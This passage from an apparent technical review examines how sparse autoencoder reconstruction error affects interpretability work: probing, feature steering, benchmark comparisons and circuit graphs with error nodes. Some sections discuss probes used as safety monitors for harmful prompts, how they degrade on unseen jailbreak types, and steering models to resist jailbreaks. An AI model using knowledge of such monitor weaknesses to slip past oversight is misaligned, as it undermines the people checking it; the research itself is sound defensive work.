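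The increase in loss shows that the model depends on this content, but it is a poor measure of how much information the content holds. Delisle and Tan measured a loss of about 3.1 nats for Gemma-2-2B on WikiText. Multiplying that by 7.5 gives about 23 nats, whereas uniform guessing over Gemma's vocabulary would give about 12.5. The altered model therefore gives high probability to wrong tokens, which suggests that removing these directions disrupted the computation as well as deleting information. The dense path overlaps with a few entries that have unusually large values, and later layers may not work properly without them. The topic test is better evidence that the path carries meaning.

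An ordinary SAE's features capture some of the dense content, so not all of it is in the error. Switching off the 787 sparse features most closely aligned with the path multiplied the loss by only 2.9. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary SAEs store the same content redundantly, across many features. An ordinary SAE may therefore reconstruct much of the dense content, but use many of its active features to do so, leaving fewer for everything else.

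Delisle and Tan measured this effect for a dense path of rank one. They removed the single direction with the most variance from the activations, trained the SAE on the rest, and added the direction back to the reconstruction. Without this change, SAEs in three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active features on that direction for tokens with the very large values. The change reduced the error outside the direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. It also reduced the rise in loss from splicing by up to 44%. Most of the improvement in reconstruction remained when they gave the SAE one fewer sparse feature to offset the extra number used for the direction.

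Even so, the Qwen SAE would leave about 22% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. One dense direction can't account for most of the missing content. It also can't account for Engels and colleagues' results, because the FVU outside the dominant direction is typically only 2% to 5% higher than the overall FVU in the two families of SAEs they used.

A dense path shares some of the drawback of adding e back, since the model again runs partly on something without named features. But an error term can point anywhere in the space, while the path is much smaller and stays the same for every token, so researchers can study its 24 dimensions directly.

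### Probing activations, reconstructions and errors

Someone who only reads an SAE's features avoids the damage from splicing but misses any information in the error. Researchers can estimate how much is missed with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's internal numbers. If a probe on x works better than a similar probe on x̂ or on the features, the SAE may have lost relevant information. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe rates a random example with the property higher than a random one without it.

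*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. The other methods, such as logistic regression, used the whole activation.

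The comparison simulates a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and keeps the best. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than when no SAE probes were available. Adding SAE probes also didn't help when training data was scarce, the classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. In a direct comparison, SAE probes won on only 2.2% of the datasets.

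Lost information is only one possible reason for an SAE probe to do worse than an ordinary probe. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they expected SAE probes to do worse with plentiful data because SAEs lose some of the activation. A commenter on the post argued that even a probe on an SAE with no error could do worse, because when a task depends on many weakly related features, an ordinary probe can combine them all, while an SAE probe can use only a few.

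*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this point. If the columns of a linear decoder W are at right angles and have length 1, multiplying W by any rotation Q gives another decoder with exactly the same reconstructions, because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. A probe that reads all the features can undo the rotation and lose nothing, but one that reads a single feature can lose a lot. Suppose two independent features have the same variance, and one of them perfectly indicates a concept. After a 45-degree rotation, each new feature mixes the two equally and accounts for only half of the concept's variance. A poor score from a probe on a few features therefore doesn't show that the missing information is in e.

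In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' results, SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while the number of features made relatively little difference. Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error also depended more on L0 than on the number of features, at the same layer and with SAEs from the same collection. The similarity would make sense if the probes were missing information that ends up in the nonlinear error, but the probing study didn't test that.

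Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes on activations with probes on full reconstructions, which avoids the limit on the number of features. The probes detected prompts that ask for help with something harmful, at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To make the task harder, the researchers tested the probes on new datasets and on types of jailbreak that weren't in the training data, and added harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

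| SAE | Drop in AUC, familiar prompts | Drop in AUC, new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The drop is the difference in score between a probe on activations and a probe on reconstructions. On familiar prompts, the probe on reconstructions did almost as well. On the new kinds of prompt, the probe on activations scored about 0.999, so the probe on reconstructions scored about 0.95. This means the probe on reconstructions ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the probe on activations. That is a serious loss for a safety monitor that sees millions of prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats closed only about a fifth of the gap, so the SAE's unfamiliarity with the text was probably not the main problem.

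Smith and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction loses relevant information. That is the most natural explanation, but the probe on reconstructions may instead have learned a direction that only worked on the training prompts, when another direction in x̂ would have worked on the new ones too. Training another probe on reconstructions of the new kinds of prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

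Neither study trained a probe on the error itself. For a linear probe that already works on activations, no further training is needed. If its weights are v, its score splits exactly into two parts:

v · x = v · x̂ + v · e

A researcher can compute both parts and check which one separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If v · e accounts for most of the separation, this probe depends mainly on information the SAE did not reconstruct.

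A new probe trained on e would be harder to interpret, because the error can contain information that the reconstruction also keeps. Suppose a feature has a strength of either 0 or 4, and the SAE shrinks 4 to 3.5. The error along the feature's direction is then 0 or 0.5, so a probe can detect the feature perfectly from either the error or the reconstruction. Comparing probes on x and x̂, as Smith and colleagues did, is a better way to find out what an SAE has lost.

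### What a new probe can read and the original model can't

A probe trained on the reconstructions can adapt to them, but the model's later layers can't because their weights are fixed. Suppose an autoencoder swaps the two entries of every activation, so that (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). A new linear probe can learn swapped weights and make the same predictions as a probe trained on the original activations. A later layer that reads the first entry receives 1 instead of 3, so its output is wrong.

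The training method in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* adds a loss term that targets only the information a new linear probe can recover. For a batch of activations and a set of target values, it fits one linear probe to the activations and another to the reconstructions, with a penalty on large weights in both. The loss term is the difference between the two probes' predictions, averaged over random targets. Training also reduces the usual squared error, which is necessary because the difference is zero whenever the reconstructions are a rotation of the activations, as in the swap above.

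The new measure treats weak signals differently. If the activations in a batch have a total squared size of σ² along some direction, the costs of omitting that direction are

squared error: σ²

difference between probes: (σ² / (σ² + c))²

where c depends on the penalty on the probes' weights. For a direction with σ² = c and another with σ² = 100c, omitting the stronger one costs 100 times as much in squared error. In the difference between probes, the costs are 0.25 and about 0.98, so the ratio is only about 4. A weak signal that a probe can still read therefore counts for relatively more.

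If the only limit were on the number of directions in the reconstruction, both measures would keep the same directions, strongest first. The order changes only if some targets count for more than others, or because of factors the simplified analysis leaves out, such as sparsity. In an experiment on synthetic data that gave one group of targets extra weight, the new method reduced the median distortion of those targets by 25.3% compared with ordinary training.

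For a language model, the paper used equally weighted random targets. It trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, with roughly 31 active per token, and the two SAEs in a pair differed only in their objective. With the new objective, the difference between probes fell by 10.6% to 11.4%, while the squared error was almost unchanged. Between 67% and 69% of random targets were clearly better preserved, and 9% to 10% were clearly worse preserved.

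When the new SAEs were then inserted into the unmodified model, the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary web text was 1% to 2.6% lower than with the ordinary SAEs, a much smaller gain than for the probes. The new SAEs did worse on a task that tests a specific behaviour, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The model's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAEs.

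Making the whole reconstruction easier to probe didn't make single features more informative either. In a pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five features scored about 0.004 lower in AUC with the new objective, across 60 groups of concepts. This method could therefore benefit a monitor that uses a probe trained on full reconstructions, but an ordinary SAE would be better for someone using the spliced model to study how GPT-2 chooses a name.

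## Do steering results come from the feature or from the altered model?

Steering means changing a model's output by changing something inside it, for example by raising the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentions the bridge in unrelated answers. Researchers steer models to control them and to test whether a feature has the effect they would expect from its label. Both uses assume that the change in output comes from the feature. But if the experimenter decodes the edited features and leaves out the error term, the model also loses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and some of the change in output may come from that loss.

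### Two ways to set a feature

Suppose a feature has strength f at some token and the experimenter wants to set it to a. The experimenter replaces f with a in the list of feature strengths and runs the decoder. This changes the decoder's output from x̂ to x̂ + (a − f)d, where d is the feature's decoder direction. Since x̂ = x − e, the later layers receive

without the error term: x + (a − f)d − e

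If the experimenter adds e back, it cancels:

with the error term: x + (a − f)d

Without the error term, every edit also splices in the SAE's reconstruction. This subtracts e at every token, even where the feature already has strength a and the edit itself does nothing. Suppose someone switches off a feature that is active on one token in a thousand. All 1,000 activations are then replaced with approximations, one of which also lacks the feature, whereas restoring the error would leave the other 999 exactly as they were. The damage can be especially bad at the special tokens that some SAEs were not trained on.

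When the SAE's reconstruction error is added back, steering with the SAE is equivalent to adding a vector to the model's activations. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* for a method that adds a fixed amount to each chosen feature. This adds the same vector at every token, so they could compute the vector once and add it without running the SAE. They compared both ways of steering at about 16,000 token positions in each of four models. The resulting activations differed by less than two parts in ten million on average, and running the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the vector.

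Clamping a feature at the value a still needs the encoder, because the amount to add depends on the feature's strength f, which varies from token to token. Wherever the feature is off, clamping adds the constant vector ad.

If the experimenter restores the error, the SAE's reconstruction never reaches the later layers in both cases. The SAE supplies only a direction and, for clamping, the feature's current strength.

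### A worked example

Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher steers a model with a feature and counts how often a behaviour appears in its outputs.

| Run | Later layers receive | Outputs with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | x | 10% |
| Spliced, not steered | x − e | 18% |
| Steered without the error | x + (a − f)d − e | 45% |
| Steered with the error | x + (a − f)d | 30% |

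If a researcher steers the model without adding back the reconstruction error and compares the result to the original model, the effect is 35 percentage points. Splicing in the autoencoder accounts for 8 of those points, so the effect measured against the spliced model is 27 points. When the error is added back, the steering effect is 20 points.

The remaining gap of 7 points is an interaction, because the same edit has a larger effect in the spliced model than in the original. The apparent effect therefore consists of 8 points from the splice, 20 from the edit and 7 from their interaction. Subtracting a spliced baseline removes the 8 points but not the 7, which appear only when the splice and the edit are both present.

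An interaction like this can appear even if the splice didn't change how later layers use the feature. In the original model, the odds of the behaviour are 1 to 9. Splicing roughly doubles them, and steering with the error restored nearly quadruples them. If the two factors multiplied, the behaviour would appear in 46% of outputs, almost exactly what the researcher found. The splice may just have raised the starting rate to a level where the same steering effect changes the percentage more.

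The interaction could also have a more specific cause. The error might contain a signal that normally suppresses the behaviour, so removing it makes the feature look more powerful. Or the splice might damage the layers that use the feature, so steering without the error underestimates the feature's effect. Whatever the cause, 20 points is the edit's effect on the original model, while the 27 points are relevant to someone who plans to use the spliced model.

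The KL divergence from an edit and a splice together can differ from the sum of their separate divergences, as it can with two SAEs. Suppose the edit alone causes a divergence of 0.05 nats and the splice alone causes 0.09. Under the small-error formula, together they could cause between about 0.006 nats, if their effects nearly cancel, and about 0.27, if they push the predictions in the same direction.

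### Controls for a steering experiment

Four controls help to separate the effect of the feature from other effects:

- An unsteered spliced run passes x̂ to the later layers without editing any feature. It shows how much of the behaviour the splice causes by itself. It is necessary only when the steered run leaves out the error, and it doesn't remove the interaction.
- A no-op edit sets the feature to the strength it already has. With the error restored, the model must then return its original output, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the code has a fault, such as a missing error term.
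- A push of equal size in a random direction shows whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.
- A comparison at matched output shift adjusts the strength of each steering method until they all change the model's predictions by the same KL divergence. This prevents a method from winning just because it pushes harder.

The no-op edit tests only the code. Any SAE passes it, even an untrained one, because adding back the reconstruction error e corrects whatever the SAE gets wrong.

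How well the random push works as a control depends on its direction. The GPT-2 small comparisons suggest that almost any feature would seem to have a special effect when compared with a completely random direction. The direction of an unrelated feature, or the difference between two unrelated activations, makes a fairer comparison.

A medical experiment illustrates why the random control matters. Basu, Patel and colleagues (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026) tried to correct models that missed urgent cases in messages about patients. One model, Steerling-8B, has no SAE but routes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts, which an experimenter can set directly. Suppressing the concepts most associated with danger corrected 17 of 85 missed cases, while suppressing random concepts corrected 26. Both interventions also made the model miss more than half of the cases it had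 caught.

### Studies that steer without the error

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) steered models without adding the reconstruction error back, and used two of the controls. They tested eight ways of training sparse features on eight models, and steered each model towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers. They measured every change against the same method's unsteered spliced run, and compared the methods at a matched shift of 0.05 nats per token from that baseline.

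Without steering, replacing the activation at a single layer with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction shifted the predictions by 0.083 to 0.097 nats, depending on the model. This was a larger change than the steering produced. The steering runs replaced the activations at every layer, so their baseline was probably even further from the original model.

Kaneko and colleagues' new method, which trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next, had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. They attribute this to more efficient steering, not better reconstruction. The spliced baseline only partly supports that explanation, because it doesn't remove the interaction between steering and reconstruction error. Their method also had the smallest splice shift in seven of the eight models, so it was usually steering a less damaged model than the competing methods were.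 Repeating the comparison with the reconstruction error added back would show how much of the advantage remains.

Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that matching the output shift also has limits. Two methods can change the predictions by the same amount even if one changes mostly sentiment words and the other also changes many unrelated words.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make models refuse harmful requests more often. They used a single prompt to find features linked to refusal, then clamped those features at high values in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. The model resisted more jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), but its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning fell. Its answers to those tests contained no refusals, so refusals didn't cause the drop.

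The paper also compares benchmark scores for the original model and for the spliced model without steering. This control would be pointless if the steered runs had added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so they probably didn't. The splice can't fully explain the lower scores, because they fell further as the clamp value rose, whereas the SAE's error on a given text is the same at every clamp value. The loss also depended on which feature was clamped. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of two refusal features lowered benchmark scores less than the other for the same improvement in refusals. An interaction between the clamp and the splice could still account for part of the loss, and only a run with the error restored would rule that out.

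Basu and colleagues also tried steering with an SAE, which they trained at layer 14 of Qwen 2.5 7B. They clamped the 20 features most associated with danger and passed the decoded activations to the later layers. They don't mention an error term in their description of the method. The clamp corrected none of the 79 cases the model had missed and spoiled none of the 65 it had caught. Doubling the clamp values or clamping random features gave exactly the same result.

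They conclude that later layers compensated for the edit, partly because the residual stream lets information bypass any single layer. But an SAE that rewrites the residual stream leaves no bypass at that layer. Other explanations seem at least as likely. The edit may have been too small, or a bug may have kept it from reaching the model. The SAE used an average of 1,455 features per token, so its reconstruction may also have been accurate enough that inserting it changed little. Qwen can respond to internal edits, because adding a vector at layer 23 changed some of its answers. A huge clamp would have been a useful control, because if even that had left every answer unchanged, the edit would almost certainly not have been reaching the model.

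### AxBench and the rebuttal

Templeton and colleagues added the reconstruction error back when they steered Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and several later studies adopted their method. The study with the best-known negative result on SAE steering also kept the error in the activation, so replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction can't explain that result.

That result comes from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ways to make a model bring a given concept into its answers. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are descriptions of SAE features, written by language models and taken from the website Neuronpedia. Each steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall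 score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering vector trained on examples) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

AxBench steers with an SAE by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation, without replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Reconstruction error could therefore have lowered the SAE's score only indirectly, if SAEs that reconstruct badly also learn worse directions. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a vector and scores more than three times as high, so vector addition doesn't explain the SAE's low score. The problem must lie in which directions the SAE provides or in how the benchmark matches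 them to concepts.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. To get around this, they chose the feature that best distinguished texts with each concept from texts without it, but the score fell slightly, to 0.157.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained much better results on the same benchmark, using Gemma-2-9B. They matched features to concepts with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag each post by topic:

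1. They measured how often each feature was active in each post, and how well this predicted each tag.
2. They discarded rare tags, and features that scored low on a measure of how strongly they affect the output.
3. They kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from those that remained.
4. They clamped each of these features with the error restored, trying strengths from 100 to 575, and rated the answers with the AxBench judge.

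For several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better. This is a large improvement for SAE features, which had scored less than 0.2 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 0.6 for LoRA.

The improvement seems to come mainly from the selection of features. The selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, and even without the filter for effect on the output. Restoring the error doesn't explain the improvement, because AxBench had never removed the error. Choosing a separate strength for each feature can't explain it alone, since AxBench did that for each concept too. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, and the scores stayed close to those in AxBench, so clamping instead of adding a vector made little difference.

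Some of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the forum tags than with the Neuronpedia labels. Perhaps "baseball" is easier for a model to process than a long automatic description. But easier concepts don't explain all of the improvement, because the selected features nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for the concept's presence.

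The two studies also set different tasks. AxBench samples hundreds of feature labels and scores the SAE on all of them, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the pairs that match best. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept someone else has chosen. The difference in tasks may also explain why picking features by how well they classify text worked for them and not for Wu and colleagues, since picking the best classifier won't help if no feature steers well towards the concept.

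### The same operation with different vectors

Assogba and colleagues compared SAE features with ordinary steering vectors more cleanly, because they added a fixed vector at the same layer in both cases. They wanted to make models resist jailbreaks without making them worse at other tasks.

For the ordinary vector, they took the average difference between the activations on plain harmful requests and on the same requests inside jailbreaks. For the SAE vector, they compared feature strengths only on the words of the harmful request, with and without the jailbreak around them. They kept the features whose strengths changed consistently and added the average change back during steering. The table shows how safe the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 100, at the best setting that lowered none of three measures of general ability (MMLU, fluency, and a test of following instructions) by more than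 10 points.

| Model | No steering | Ordinary vector | SAE vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 |

The SAE vector did clearly better in Llama and Qwen, slightly better in the smaller Gemma model, and about equally well in the larger one. Neither method inserted an SAE into the model, so the differences come from the vectors.

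Using an SAE doesn't guarantee a good steering vector. In Llama, Assogba and colleagues also built an SAE vector from whole prompts, ranking features only by how much they changed on average. Steering with this vector made the model safe but nearly useless for anything else. Effective steering often needed tens or hundreds of features, which may partly explain why earlier studies that used only a few had worse results.

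### Does a more accurate SAE steer better?

Assogba and colleagues tested this with 13 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, all at the same layer but with different target sparsities. For each one, they measured L0, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and how much steering could improve safety for a given loss of general ability. Neither L0 nor FVU alone predicted the result. More accurate SAEs didn't consistently steer better, and neither did sparser ones. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that sparsity made little difference to their AxBench scores.

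The algebra makes this less surprising. Assogba and colleagues added the reconstruction error back, so the later layers never received the inaccurate reconstructions. FVU could affect steering only through the features the SAE had learned and how well their strengths revealed the effect of a jailbreak. An SAE can have good directions for refusal even if it misses a large part of the activation, while one that reconstructs almost everything can split refusal among many features that also respond to other things.

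The result therefore doesn't show that reconstruction error is harmless in steering. If the experimenter doesn't add the error back, an SAE with a higher FVU removes more of the original activation at every token, and reconstruction accuracy would probably matter more. Assogba and colleagues also expect extremely poor reconstruction to hurt steering even when the error is added back. Their comparison covers one kind of task and a limited range of SAEs, so it can't rule that out.

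Someone choosing an SAE for steering would do better to test the steering itself on a validation set than to rely on published FVU and L0 figures. Those figures are easier to compare, but they measure reconstruction error and sparsity, not how well the SAE steers.

### What restoring the error leaves open

Restoring the reconstruction error undoes the change caused by inserting the autoencoder, but a large enough edit can still push the activation far outside its normal range. In AxBench, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction for every steering method. At the earlier layers, it eventually made the concept less noticeable too. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful than prompting in real products.

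The damage can be severe even when the target score looks excellent. When Assogba and colleagues put no limit on the loss of general ability, their method raised Llama's safety score from 67.5 to 99.3, but its fluency fell from 99.8 to zero. Gibberish counts as safe because it contains no harmful instructions. Llama's MMLU score fell only from 68.2 to 64.4, so a multiple-choice test can show almost none of the damage that makes a model's writing unreadable. Steering experiments should therefore include a test of free text.

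Clamping a feature also doesn't guarantee that the edited activation has the intended feature strength. If the encoder computes the feature's value using the vector w, adding (a − f)d changes that value by (a − f)(w · d), which equals the intended change only if w · d is 1. For example, if w · d is 0.8 and the experimenter raises a feature from 2 to 10, running the encoder again gives 8.4. The same edit can also change the values of other features whose encoder vectors overlap with d. This doesn't make the steering wrong, because the later layers don't use the SAE's encoder, but "feature set to 10" describes the decoder's input better than the model's new state.

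Successful steering doesn't confirm a feature's label either. The 25 features that Assogba and colleagues ranked highest in Llama include one for legal limits on free speech, which seems relevant to refusals, but others have labels about musicians and healthy drinks. The musician feature often responds to passages about dangerous behaviour, which its label doesn't mention. Some of the other features may help for similar reasons, or may contribute little to the combined vector. The experiment shows that the later layers respond to the whole vector as intended, but not what each feature represents.

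Suppressing a feature may not fully remove its concept, because the error can also contain traces of it. If the SAE shrinks a concept's strength from 4 to 3.5, for example, the other 0.5 still reaches the later layers when the experimenter sets the feature to zero and restores the error. Leaving the error out would remove this remainder, but it would also bring back all the other damage from splicing. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a suppressed behaviour can return through the part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained, while the feature is still clamped.

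## Do circuit explanations with error nodes describe the original model?

The unexplained error is an even bigger problem for researchers who want to explain a whole computation, from the prompt to the predicted next word. They describe the computation as a circuit, a graph in which each node is a feature at a particular token and each edge shows how strongly one node affects another. Where the SAEs fail to reconstruct part of the model's activations, researchers usually add an error node to the graph. The graph then adds up to the model's real output, but the error nodes are vectors that nobody can interpret.

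### Building a circuit from features and errors

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built such graphs for Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer, and treated every feature and error term as part of the model. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

Their main task was subject-verb agreement. In one example, the model reads "The teacher" or "The teachers" and has to choose between "is" and "are". This measures its preference:

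m = log P(are) − log P(is)

To measure a node's indirect effect, the experimenter runs the model on "The teacher", replaces the node's value with the one it has for "The teachers", and records the change in m. A feature that tracks whether the subject is plural has a large effect, while a feature with the same value for both inputs has none. For an error node, the experimenter replaces the whole error vector at that layer and token.

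Testing every node this way would take a separate run for each, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They multiplied the change in a node's value by the slope of m with respect to that node, using slopes at ten points between the two values. They then kept only the nodes and edges whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold.

To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value over the task's sentences and measured the model's preference again:

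faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A circuit that reproduces the full model's preference scores 1. The formula resembles loss recovered with a mean baseline, but it measures one narrow choice rather than prediction of general text. Marks and colleagues applied the test only from layer 2 onwards because the earliest layers mostly respond to specific words, which differed between the sentences used to build the circuits and those used to test them.

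Circuits of autoencoder features and error nodes accounted for most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, on average over four kinds of sentence. Circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. But an error node is a vector, so it can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore consider the comparison unfair, and they also tested the circuits without error nodes.

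### Removing the error nodes

Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful even large circuits could be. Removing only the MLP and attention errors did less damage. Similarly, splicing in residual-stream SAEs raised the loss more than splicing in SAEs on MLP or attention outputs.

Marks and colleagues also measured completeness, defined as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. Ideally it is zero, because the rest of the model shouldn't be able to do the task. Removing only a few features eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node left in place.

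So the model can't do the task without the features, and does it badly without the errors. This makes it hard to say what share of the behaviour a circuit explains. If the model needs both a feature and a signal in the error to choose the right verb, removing either one reduces performance to zero, so each seems responsible for all of it.

The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpret in most detail is much less faithful than the averages suggest. It covers sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". They used a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. A larger circuit would be more faithful but harder to read. In their interpretation, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundary of the relative clause and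 help carry this information past it, and later features promote the matching verb form. This mechanism is plausible, but the circuit reproduces only about a fifth of the model's preference, and some of its nodes are error nodes.

An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it relied heavily on gender. They then removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its output's accuracy as a predictor of gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. To do this, they only had to find the features responsible for the unwanted behaviour, not explain everything the classifier did.

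### What the errors did in Gemma-2 2B

A 2025 experiment examined what the residual-stream errors contribute to the same kind of task in Gemma-2 2B, using public SAEs from Gemma Scope. After phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model had to give a plural verb like "go" a higher probability than "goes".

Averaging faithfulness over prompts can be misleading. When the model hardly prefers either verb, the score's denominator is close to zero and the score can become enormous. Keeping only the 16,433 prompts, out of 50,538, on which the model clearly preferred the right verb lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The new average was still misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

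The formula in *Sparse Feature Circuits* averages the preferences before dividing, so a few uncertain prompts can't distort the result as badly. But the result can still hide that a circuit works on only half of the prompts.

When the experimenters then replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages, at every layer except the final two, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Removing the errors at a few neighbouring early layers did little harm, but removing them across eight layers did much more harm. The errors at layers 11 to 18 mattered most, and faithfulness fell to about 0.3 without them. The model may be able to compensate for a short gap by recomputing the lost signal at a later layer.

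Their proposed explanation is cross-layer superposition, in which the model builds a feature gradually over several layers. An SAE at one layer might capture the finished feature but leave the unfinished versions in its error. In this task, the finished feature would be the one for plural subjects that appears at layer 18.

To test this, they removed the errors and then set later features back to their original values. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone wasn't enough, which suggests that the errors did more than help to build that feature. Restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness from 0.13 to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on how they removed the errors.

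The errors therefore seem to influence the verb mostly through those features. This doesn't show that the errors contain unfinished versions of the features, because restoring a plural-subject feature gives the later layers the information that the subject is plural, however the model originally computed this. The errors could instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs never learned, which then activate the features at layers 18 and 19.

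The experimenters found it strange that a dozen SAEs in a row would miss the same features in such a common task. This may be less strange given that tokens with unusually harmful reconstructions at one layer of GPT-2 small often had them at other layers too.

A commenter suggested that adding the errors back may help only because, without them, the reconstructions are so unlike real activations that the later MLPs malfunction. But when the experimenters swapped in the errors from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject, the model shifted towards the other verb form. The errors must therefore contain some information about the sentence they came from, although unnatural activations could still account for part of the damage.

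They hadn't checked whether the effect came from the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. They also tried to train a crosscoder, a sparse network that uses one set of features for several layers. It could have tested cross-layer superposition more directly, but it didn't train well enough to use.

The same project trained probes on the error itself, some of them to detect properties of statements about cities, such as whether a statement was true or which of two people had made it. The probes could read these properties from the error, but when trained with logistic regression, those on the whole activation were the most accurate. The probes on the error had beaten those on the activation in earlier training with a general-purpose optimiser at default settings. That advantage probably came from the training method, since all the probes improved after the switch to logistic regression.

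### Transcoders and the two replacement models

SAEs are awkward for tracing circuits because they describe activations and not the computation between them. If an MLP lies between two SAE features, the effect of one on the other depends on how the MLP's neurons respond, and that depends on everything else in the activation. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP itself. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, it takes the MLP's input h and predicts the MLP's output y:

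z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z contains the strengths of the transcoder's features, and f keeps most of them at zero. Because the transcoder can replace the MLP, an earlier feature can feed directly into a later one.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, while the largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of about 21.7%. The researchers used the transcoders to build two kinds of replacement model.

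The global replacement model runs on any text, with transcoder outputs replacing all MLP outputs and no error terms. Its attention heads work normally. As with several inserted SAEs, errors can build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the prompts were harder than average text, and agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

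The local replacement model applies to one prompt only. To build it, the researcher:

1. runs the original model on the prompt and records its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide the activations;
2. replaces the MLPs with transcoders and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation at their recorded values;
3. adds an error term at each layer and token, equal to the original MLP output minus the transcoder's output.

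All the activations and the final output then match the original model's exactly. Since attention and normalisation are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, embeddings and errors. These contributions are the edges of the circuit, which Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph.

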